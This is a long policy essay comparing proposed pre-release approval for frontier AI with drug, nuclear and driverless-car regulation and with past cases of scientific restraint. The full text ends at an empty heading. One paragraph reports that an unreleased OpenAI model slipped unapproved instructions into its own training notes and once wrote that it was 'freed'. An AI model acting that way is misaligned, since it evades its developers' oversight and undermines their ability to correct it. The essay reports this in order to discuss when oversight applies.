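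Kelsey delayed approving thalidomide because she was worried about thin data and reports of nerve damage in British patients. She didn't foresee the birth defects. Her delay protected Americans because people in other countries were already taking the drug, and the evidence of harm came from them. But about 20,000 American patients still took thalidomide in what the Embryo Project Encyclopedia calls an unregulated trial, because the law let companies give experimental drugs to doctors with almost no supervision.

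In October 1962 Congress closed most of these gaps. According to the FDA's history, firms now had to provide proof that a drug was safe and substantial evidence that it worked. Congress also ended automatic approval, so a drug could go on sale only after the agency had approved it.

Medicines therefore only partly support the historical premise. People took drugs for centuries before anybody had to prove anything about them, and Congress acted after deaths and injuries, much as it had with steamboats. But under rules dating from 1938 and 1962, new drugs do have to be studied before they are sold.

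How long does the testing take? *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives about 10.5 years from the start of phase I to approval for the period 2011 to 2020, made up of 2.3 years for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for the regulator's review. Other samples come out somewhat lower:

- *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 8 years from first trials to approval, with a range of 4 to 20.
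- *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found 7.9 years for nine small companies, and 13.5 years counting from their first financing.
- *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found a median of 7.2 years from first trial to application for rare-disease drugs that the FDA approved between mid-2020 and mid-2023. One of them, the cancer drug adagrasib, needed only 2.9.

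By the first of these estimates, the officials' review takes about an eighth of the total time. The company spends the rest planning and running trials, recruiting patients and waiting for results. Doubling the regulator's staff could shorten the process by some months, but not by half.

*Timelines of translational science* also measured from the beginning of the underlying technology. By that count, the median times were 29 years to the first human trial and 36 years to the first approved drug. This is medicine's closest parallel to "decades of study before use", but no law required the wait. For most of that time, researchers had no drug good enough to try.

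### The Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna injected the first volunteer with its vaccine on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing theirs in a trial of about 44,000 people in late July, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 11 December, eleven months after the genome was published. The FDA gave it full approval in August 2021.

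The companies saved time by overlapping the trial phases and by making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, while governments carried much of the financial risk. The virus was also spreading so fast that the Pfizer trial needed only a few months to record 170 infections, 162 of them in people who had received the placebo. Other researchers had already spent decades studying messenger RNA, the molecule these vaccines use, and years studying the spike protein of related coronaviruses. Advocates of quick approval and of long study can both cite this case, since the eleven months of work built on that earlier research.

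Extra funding couldn't speed up the search for rare side effects of the Covid-19 vaccines. If a side effect strikes each person with probability *p*, the chance that a trial of *n* people contains no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If no cases occur, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in the Pfizer trial, so it could have missed any effect rarer than about 1 in 7,000. Doctors recognised that the messenger RNA vaccines occasionally inflamed the heart muscle, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had received them. American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in April 2021 after finding six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses.

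Even with the best approval system, people discover some dangers only after release. The system makes sure that these are rare or slow to appear, and that somebody is looking for them.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power fits the historical premise better than medicines do, because licensing was in place before the first commercial plants opened. Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Britain opened Calder Hall, the first nuclear station to supply electricity on a commercial scale, in 1956, and the first large American station began working at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, at the end of 1957. Governments spent much of those 14 or 15 years making bombs, plutonium and submarine engines, and until 1954 American law did not let private companies own reactors. Engineers learned a lot during that time, but nobody had set it aside to study safety.

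The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build reactors once they had a construction permit and run them once they had an operating licence. The Atomic Energy Commission, which issued both, was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. In 1956 its own advisory committee on safety said that too little was known to assure the public that a proposed fast reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission issued the construction permit anyway, on condition that the builders answer the open questions later. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming anyone outside. Congress split the agency in 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible only for regulation.

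Rules for nuclear plants multiplied through the 1970s, often while plants were under construction. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a strong supporter of nuclear power, wrote in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that new requirements during that decade increased the steel needed for a comparable plant by 41% and the piping by 50%, and that construction time grew from about seven years to twelve. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and replace it.

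AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies for lessons about AI, says in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. That figure is probably about the whole difference in cost between the cheapest and most expensive plants, not just the part caused by oversight. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that the cheapest American reactors of the 1960s cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, while the most expensive of those finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost around $11,000. Even Cohen, who blamed regulators for most of the increase, estimated that they raised costs by a factor of four.

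Other economists attribute less of the cost increase to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traces over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, had more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Regulation's share is hard to separate because inspectors require paperwork and rework, which add to supervision costs. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but Lovering and colleagues found that costs there fell as the industry built more of them.

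The NRC took four years, from 2008 to 2012, to license the newest American reactors, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The first entered service eleven years later, and the project cost more than twice its original budget, partly because its builders started with an unfinished design and badly made components.

AI Impacts argues that restricting a technology can slow the learning that would have made it safer. Until about 1970, the cost per kilowatt of nuclear power fell by a steady fraction with each doubling of capacity. Rules and public opposition then reduced the number of plants, so engineers got less practice at building them cheaply and safely, and the high cost discouraged further orders. Anyone planning a long study period for advanced AI has to consider this effect.

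### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are an AI product with an unusually long public record of testing. Russell (2023) recalled in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* that a self-driving Mercedes drove on a German autobahn in 1987. Google started its own project in 2009, with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, began regular tests with an empty driver's seat in a suburb of Phoenix in 2017. It opened a paid driverless service there to the public in October 2020, 11 years after Google's project began and 33 years after the autobahn drive.

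Federal law required very little proof that driverless cars were safe before they were used. American carmakers certify for themselves that a car meets the national standards, and Arizona required almost nothing more. California is stricter, and a company there needs separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to open the service and charge for rides. In August 2023, Waymo received permission to run a full paid service in San Francisco.

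Its rival Cruise received the same permission on the same day and lost it within three months. In October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. State officials suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of leaving the dragging out of its first account. General Motors later stopped funding the service. There had also been a death during testing in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away.

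Waymo's safety record since then is good. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury. By September 2025 Waymo had counted 127 million miles. These figures come from the company, although the comparison was peer reviewed, and serious crashes are so rare that the 85% estimate has a wide margin of error.

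It is still not settled whether driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic as for the vaccine trial. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate, a maker would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

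Nobody could have met that standard before carrying passengers. California avoids the problem by letting self-driving car companies expose more people to their cars as their safety records improve, and by withdrawing a company's permit when the state can no longer believe its account. This combines premarket approval with iterative deployment, in which developers release successively stronger systems and learn from each. It works because one faulty car harms a few people at most, and the state can order the whole fleet off the road the same week.

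### What delays cost

The standard complaint about requiring approval is that the delay causes deaths that nobody counts. *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, says that the FDA's slowness causes more deaths than would result from quickly approving drugs that later had to be withdrawn. The article gives no figures, but economists have tried to estimate them.

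Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. The best evidence against him comes from a review the same law required. The FDA reexamined more than 3,400 products it had accepted between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone, and found that about three in ten lacked good evidence that they worked. If many of the earlier drugs were useless, patients lost less from the fall in new ones.

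From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs approved in those years that later proved unsafe. But in 2008 Carpenter and two medical researchers showed that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn or given a severe warning later. The two findings are compatible, and they suggest that hiring more reviewers helps but rushing the existing ones is dangerous. Neither is evidence for skipping the trials, where roughly nine in ten drugs fail.

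The heart drug practolol shows both the harm and the benefit of delaying a drug's approval. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that practolol, already on sale in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Heart drugs of this kind do save many lives, and Americans got them late. But practolol damaged the eyes and the lining of the abdomen in some patients, and its maker soon withdrew it from general use.

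AI Impacts estimates that blocking nuclear reactors causes thousands of uncounted deaths a year in some countries, because people breathe smoke from coal plants instead. That is plausible, since coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than reactors do. But the NRC is responsible only for the plants its rules prevented, and low gas prices and slow growth in demand prevented others.

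AI Impacts suggests that regulators accept such losses because officials are blamed for approving something harmful, get little credit for approving something good, and usually escape blame for holding a good product back. People harmed by a bad drug know which drug it was, while patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know it exists. AI Impacts says its post is partly speculative, but the incentive is plausible and would apply to an AI regulator as well.

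The asymmetry is weaker when the people waiting can organise. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency created quicker routes to approval. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which patients' groups strongly wanted, although none of its eleven outside advisers judged the evidence sufficient. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out that the agency already varies what counts as proof depending on the product. An AI agency would also face rich and well-organised applicants, so it could easily err by being too permissive.

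The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the AI Now project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, critics of the delay can't remove it and keep the benefits of the drugs, because without the testing requirement nobody would know which drugs to take.

### Proposals for an AI approval agency

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Two months later, Stuart Russell told the same subcommittee that providers of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches must show that their products meet safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells them. He said "so be it" if AI companies couldn't do the same.

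Russell also admitted that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit exactly those systems that threaten human survival. He proposed starting with a ban on plainly unacceptable conduct, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, and a requirement for a working off switch. Meeting these requirements would be necessary for safety but wouldn't prove it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, is the most detailed plan of this kind. The British institute compared foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other firms build their products, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and judged the models at least as complex and possibly as dangerous. The plan would require developers to notify regulators of large training runs, submit to outside audits and get approval before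 releasing a model. Applications in critical fields such as medicine would need a separate approval. The institute also warned that high compliance costs could protect the largest companies from competition, and that the regulator might come to depend on the industry's experts.

The AI Now Institute disagrees about what should need approval. It argues that an approval system works best for a specific application, where a tester can check whether it does its job, because nobody can list in advance all the possible harms of a general-purpose model. This objection is serious if the regulator has to certify a model for every use, but weaker if it tests for a short list of catastrophic abilities, as Altman and Russell suggested. Carpenter and Ezell have related doubts. Drug approval depends on a product officials can identify, risks they know how to measure and tests they can watch, and the most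 advanced AI currently meets these conditions only partly.

Geoffrey Hinton revived the idea in autumn 2026. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports his view that a drug company has to do about $1 billion worth of work to convince the FDA. He said this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". His figure is about right. For the nine start-ups in the biologics study, the average amounts raised from first financing to approval add up to about $1.1 billion per company, though a few big spenders pull the average up.

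Speed is a harder problem. In an interview for Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*, the analyst Alan al-Qareh says a drug takes ten years to reach a patient, while an AI model is out of date in six months. He would make companies buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers judge the risk. Insurance works well for harms that money can repair, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

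The industry's own plans involve a much shorter wait. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body that would examine models for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of entering the American market. Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. Regulators take more than a year on average to review a drug after a decade of trials, so 30 days is closer to a quick inspection than to a medical trial. An examination of that length could catch a model that readily helps with a cyberattack, but it could not reveal harm that takes months of use to appear.

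### What the law requires in late 2026

| Regime | What a developer must do before release | Can an authority refuse release in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, medicines | Run trials and submit the results | Yes |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft | No, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
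| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publish a safety framework | No |
| US federal framework | Give the government access for up to 30 days, officially by choice | No published power to refuse |

The European rules come closest to requiring proof of safety before use, because they make testing a legal duty. Libnanews' *AI* summarises Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations that include simulated attacks on the model, and prompt reports of serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply, but they can release a model without waiting for regulators to confirm it. The Act also requires sellers of high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, to check them against set standards before sale. Most sellers may do the checking themselves, and these duties have yet to take effect.

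American states have settled on requiring disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced this partly to the controversy over an earlier California bill, after which legislators put less weight on liability and more on transparency. California's law, SB 53, concerns catastrophic risks, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. However, R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that published reports could expose trade secrets, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state rules.

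The federal government has meanwhile improvised a more unusual approach. An executive order of June 2026 told officials to design a process in which developers let the government examine new models before release. In late July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear which models counted and whether taking part was truly voluntary. In August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. In the preceding weeks, the government had used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the states demand information but have no veto, while the federal government has used something like a veto without published tests, so neither system amounts to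 approval as a drug company would understand it.

It also matters when approval is required. In October, Entrepreneur reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had sometimes slipped unapproved instructions into its own work notes during training, and in one case had written that it was "freed". OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare and held the model back. Approval required only before sale would have come after all of this, and a company can use such a model internally for months without selling anything. Drug law addresses the equivalent problem by requiring registration before a drug is first tested in humans. A comparable AI rule would have to apply before internal deployment or before a large training run, and no law in Europe or the American states requires a developer to get permission at either point.

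## Technologies that were held back

Restraint means holding back from developing or using a technology that somebody has good reason to want. Scientists can agree on a moratorium, a profession can treat a line of work as taboo, or a government can ban it. The proposals to delay superintelligence ask for this kind of restraint, so technologies that were held back are closer precedents than medicines or reactors. Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024) offers much the same precedents as the 2023 pause letter and adds advanced bioweapons.

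An abandoned technology doesn't count as held back if nobody wanted to pay for it. The United States spent about 15 years and $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The radiation worried people, but the programme would probably have ended anyway because long-range missiles could already do the job more cheaply. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test and includes only cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The test is hard to apply because most abandoned technologies were both risky and expensive.

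| Technology | What people held back | Began | How long | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | July 1974 | 7 months | Graded safety rules from 1976; first drug in 1982 |
| Heritable genome editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | 2015 | 11 years and continuing | One scientist broke the norm in 2018 |
| Solar geoengineering | Published research, later outdoor tests | Before 2006 | Decades | A handful of small tests; no country uses it |
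| Mirror life | Any self-reproducing mirror cell | December 2024 | Nearly 2 years and continuing | Nobody can build one yet |
| Genetically modified crops (EU) | New approvals | 1998 | About 5½ years | Approvals resumed, but European farmers grow very little |
| Golden rice | Release to farmers | 2000 | 21 years to the first approval | A Philippine court halted planting in 2024 |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Deliberate infection of volunteers | 2020 | About a year | Ordinary vaccine trials finished first |

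### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a method simple enough for any good laboratory to use.

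In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to end the general halt, which had lasted seven months. They replaced it with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, mainly the use of bacterial strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists kept a few experiments off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which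 paid for most American work in the field, issued guidelines that were binding on everyone it funded.

The most useful study came afterwards, under those rules. NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* inside a maximum-containment laboratory and then exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice almost never became infected, though the virus itself infected them easily. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, and within about five years most experiments needed no special precautions.

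The rules slowed some researchers down. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to Porton Down, a former British germ-warfare laboratory, because it had no laboratory at home secure enough to satisfy the NIH. Scientists working with Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, instead built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and made human insulin in bacteria that August. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982. Some researchers also broke the rules. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a carrier for the DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the material.

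Asilomar, which people who want to slow AI often cite as a model, is a precedent for a halt of months. Even the guidelines came out less than two years after the halt began. The scientists could keep it short because they were asking a narrow question about laboratory safety, which experiments could answer. They deliberately set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The public had little say, except in a few places such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, where the city council stopped the riskier experiments for about seven months until a panel of residents had examined them.

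### Heritable genome editing

The second of those deferred questions came up again forty years later, when CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen point, made it practical to edit a human embryo. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes to descendants. Many European countries had banned such changes since the 1990s, when nobody could make them reliably.

In March 2015 two groups of scientists published appeals against trying heritable gene editing in patients. That October a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, took the same view. According to UN News (2015), the committee wanted doctors to edit genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and never in a way that altered descendants. Gènéthique's *UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee calls for a moratorium on DNA editing techniques* adds that the committee warned of eugenics.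 In December the organisers of an international summit in Washington wrote that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. The edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and simpler methods already protect the children of HIV-positive fathers from infection. He had told several foreign scientists about his plans, and none stopped him or alerted the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

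In March 2019, eighteen scientists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, asked governments for a moratorium on the clinical use of heritable human genome editing, with a fixed initial term of perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself if it first gave notice and consulted others. No government adopted the proposal as written. In May 2025, three bodies that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium.

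Many countries already restrict heritable genome editing. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has repeatedly renewed a 2015 rule that stops the FDA from considering applications to do so. However, the taboo has weakened. In autumn 2025, an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the procedure could be made safe, and at least one other company was pursuing similar work.

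The norm has mostly held for eleven years, with one known breach, but demand is also small. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so only a few would need editing. The norm will be much harder to maintain if editing becomes safe enough to sell to parents who want taller or cleverer children.

### Solar geoengineering

No country has tried the most discussed form of solar geoengineering, which would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

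For decades climate scientists avoided writing about geoengineering. One reason was moral hazard, the worry that governments would cut emissions less if they thought they had a cheap alternative. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo with an essay in 2006. According to AI Impacts, scientists published one or two papers a year before that and more than 50 in 2009.

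Most geoengineering research has been done with computer models. *U.N. Body Urges Caution on Synthetic Bacteria, Geoengineering* (Global Issues, 2010) reported that a scientific body advising the parties to the UN biodiversity convention had urged caution. That October the parties asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might harm biodiversity until the science was adequate, with an exception for small experiments. The request is not binding, and the United States never joined the convention.

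AI Impacts counts two serious attempts since 2010 to test stratospheric spraying outdoors, and neither test took place. British scientists planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose held by a balloon, but cancelled the test in 2012 amid protests and a patent dispute. A Harvard team hoped to release a kilogram or two of chalk dust in the stratosphere. In 2021 it proposed to test its balloon and equipment over northern Sweden without releasing any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

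Both experiments involved too little material to change the climate, but opponents worried about what would follow. Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) quotes the climate scientist Katharine Ricke, who calls this anxiety "very well-founded". The same article mentions a handful of small outdoor experiments that did go ahead. Its count is broader than the one AI Impacts used because it includes other kinds of geoengineering.

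As with nuclear power, restraint has held back learning. AI Impacts notes that opponents reject geoengineering experiments partly because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. During the long wait, climate models have improved, but almost no measurements have been made. AI Impacts still calls the risks of geoengineering "much smaller" than those of continued warming. That seems overconfident, given its own argument that countries won't act without outdoor experiments to measure the risks of geoengineering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board was more careful in May 2025, writing that the technology could cool the planet relatively quickly but might have a wide range of unintended effects. One danger is termination shock. If spraying offset a lot of warming and then stopped suddenly, most of that warming would return within a decade or two.

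Some people would oppose solar geoengineering even if more were known about it. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, doubts the wisdom of even researching it, arguing that climate change has so far done little damage to human societies and that governments would have no clear threshold for starting. Meanwhile, an American start-up, Make Sunsets, has been releasing small balloons of sulphur dioxide since 2022, and in 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that included small outdoor tests. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) judges current governance unfit to guide changes on this scale. The restraint came mostly from scientists, funders and campaigners, who have little influence over a private company with its own money.

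### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life uses only one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Enzymes, antibodies and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise their targets by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape most of the things that kill ordinary ones.

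In *Regenesis*, George Church and Ed Regis proposed mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect the rest of nature, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. In December 2024, however, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants and spread without natural limits. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that they published a 299-page technical report alongside the article and thought the ability to build such an organism was at least a decade away. Several of them had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal. Kate Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped once she understood the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

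Not everyone accepts the biology behind the warnings about mirror bacteria. In an article from the American Association of Immunologists, AAI (2025), the immunologist Perrin complains that too little attention was paid to what the immune system and existing drugs could do against them. British government advisers, cited in kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, pointed out that a reversed shape might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. A mirror bacterium would also find less food, since it could not digest many ordinary nutrients.

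Researchers can test some of this without building the organism. As *Microbial Primer* explains, an ordinary bacterium given mirror-image food faces the same mismatch as a mirror bacterium given ordinary food, so scientists can feed mirror-image nutrients to normal *E. coli* and see how well it grows and adapts. They can also find out which immune responses and predators depend on handedness, and how strongly. These experiments are a good example of work for a study period, but they test one part of the problem at a time and can't show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or a lung.

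Scientists and officials responded fairly quickly. In February 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board recommended that international safeguards be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

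The firmest rule on mirror organisms so far is in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published on 20 July. The policy bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to that category. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the ban does not cover most purely computational design work or research paid for entirely with private money. Officials say that extending it to privately funded research would need new legislation. Agencies have until January 2027 to write the detailed rules.

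It is harder to decide what to restrict before a complete mirror cell exists. Mirror proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which makes them promising as drugs. A mirror ribosome (the machinery that assembles proteins) would make them much cheaper to produce, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

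Critics think the alarm about mirror life does harm. *Mirror Life* argues that scientists have repeatedly called for bans on new technologies, and that "the disasters never arrived, but the benefits did". That is roughly right for recombinant DNA, but leaded petrol and CFCs are counterexamples. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* complains more mildly that the discussion has concentrated on danger and neglected the opportunities. But Adamala and her colleagues wanted work on mirror molecules to continue, and that work has most of the practical value. A presentation in the National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025) describes the practical benefit of mirror bacteria as limited and says that scientists could plausibly create them in 10 to 30 years.

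Mirror life is the best existing example of experts studying a catastrophic hazard long before anyone can produce it, but it is also unusually easy to hold back. *Biological risk from the mirror world* calls the field minor and lightly funded, so abandoning it means that scientists lose a few careers' worth of work and investors lose almost nothing. Think Global Health's *Mirror life* adds that building a mirror bacterium would still take enormous resources and skill, which gives governments time to keep it out of reach of most people who might misuse it.

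### What restraint cost patients and farmers

When restraint works, some people miss out on the technology's benefits. Genetically modified crops are the best-known example. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. European governments stopped approving new ones in 1998 and did not resume until 2004, and most European farmers still cannot or do not grow them. In 2016 a large review by the US National Academies found no solid evidence that the modified crops on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Europe lost fairly little because it is rich and well fed.

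Golden rice was meant to reduce vitamin A deficiency. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced in 2000 that they had added genes to rice so that the grain contained beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to a widely used estimate by the World Health Organization, a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months of losing their sight. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice, and in 2013 protesters tore up a trial field in the Philippines. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for farmers to grow, but in April 2024 an appeals court halted planting until officials could prove that it was safe.

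The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India alone had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because Golden Rice was delayed. They wrongly assumed that the rice had been ready since about 2000. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and researchers at Syngenta did not produce one with up to 23 times as much until 2005. When breeders put the genes into local varieties, early trials in the Philippines gave disappointing harvests, and the breeders had to start again with a different line. Ordinary plant breeding therefore accounts for some of the delay. Regulation also slowed the breeding, because every new line needed its own permits and tests, so it is hard to say how much of the delay opponents caused.

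Vaccine challenge trials raise the same difficulty over a shorter period. Researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then infect them on purpose, which takes about two months and dozens of people instead of the many months and tens of thousands of people needed for a conventional trial. Ethics committees have allowed challenge trials for diseases including malaria, cholera and influenza. In 2020 some 38,000 people offered to take part in one for Covid-19, but British doctors didn't infect the first volunteer until March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

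AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that a faster start would have brought the vaccines forward by two months. By spreading the American toll evenly over 25 months, it concludes that this would have saved $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 lives in the United States. A second method, which compares deaths before and after vaccination, gives only 20,000 lives. Another study, described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimates a saving of one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life.

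The two-month figure depends on AI Impacts' assumption that researchers could have prepared for a challenge trial by July 2020, but its own figure for the fastest possible preparation is eight months. Researchers who started the day Chinese scientists published the genome in January would have been ready in September and finished in November, about when Pfizer and Moderna announced the results of their ordinary trials. A challenge trial would have saved much time only if researchers had cut corners on preparation or done the groundwork before the pandemic. Some doctors also thought challenge trials were unnecessary. In Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, Kirsten Lyke of the University of Maryland points out that the virus was common enough for ordinary trials to be feasible, as the Pfizer trial had shown.

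### Two attempts to count the cases

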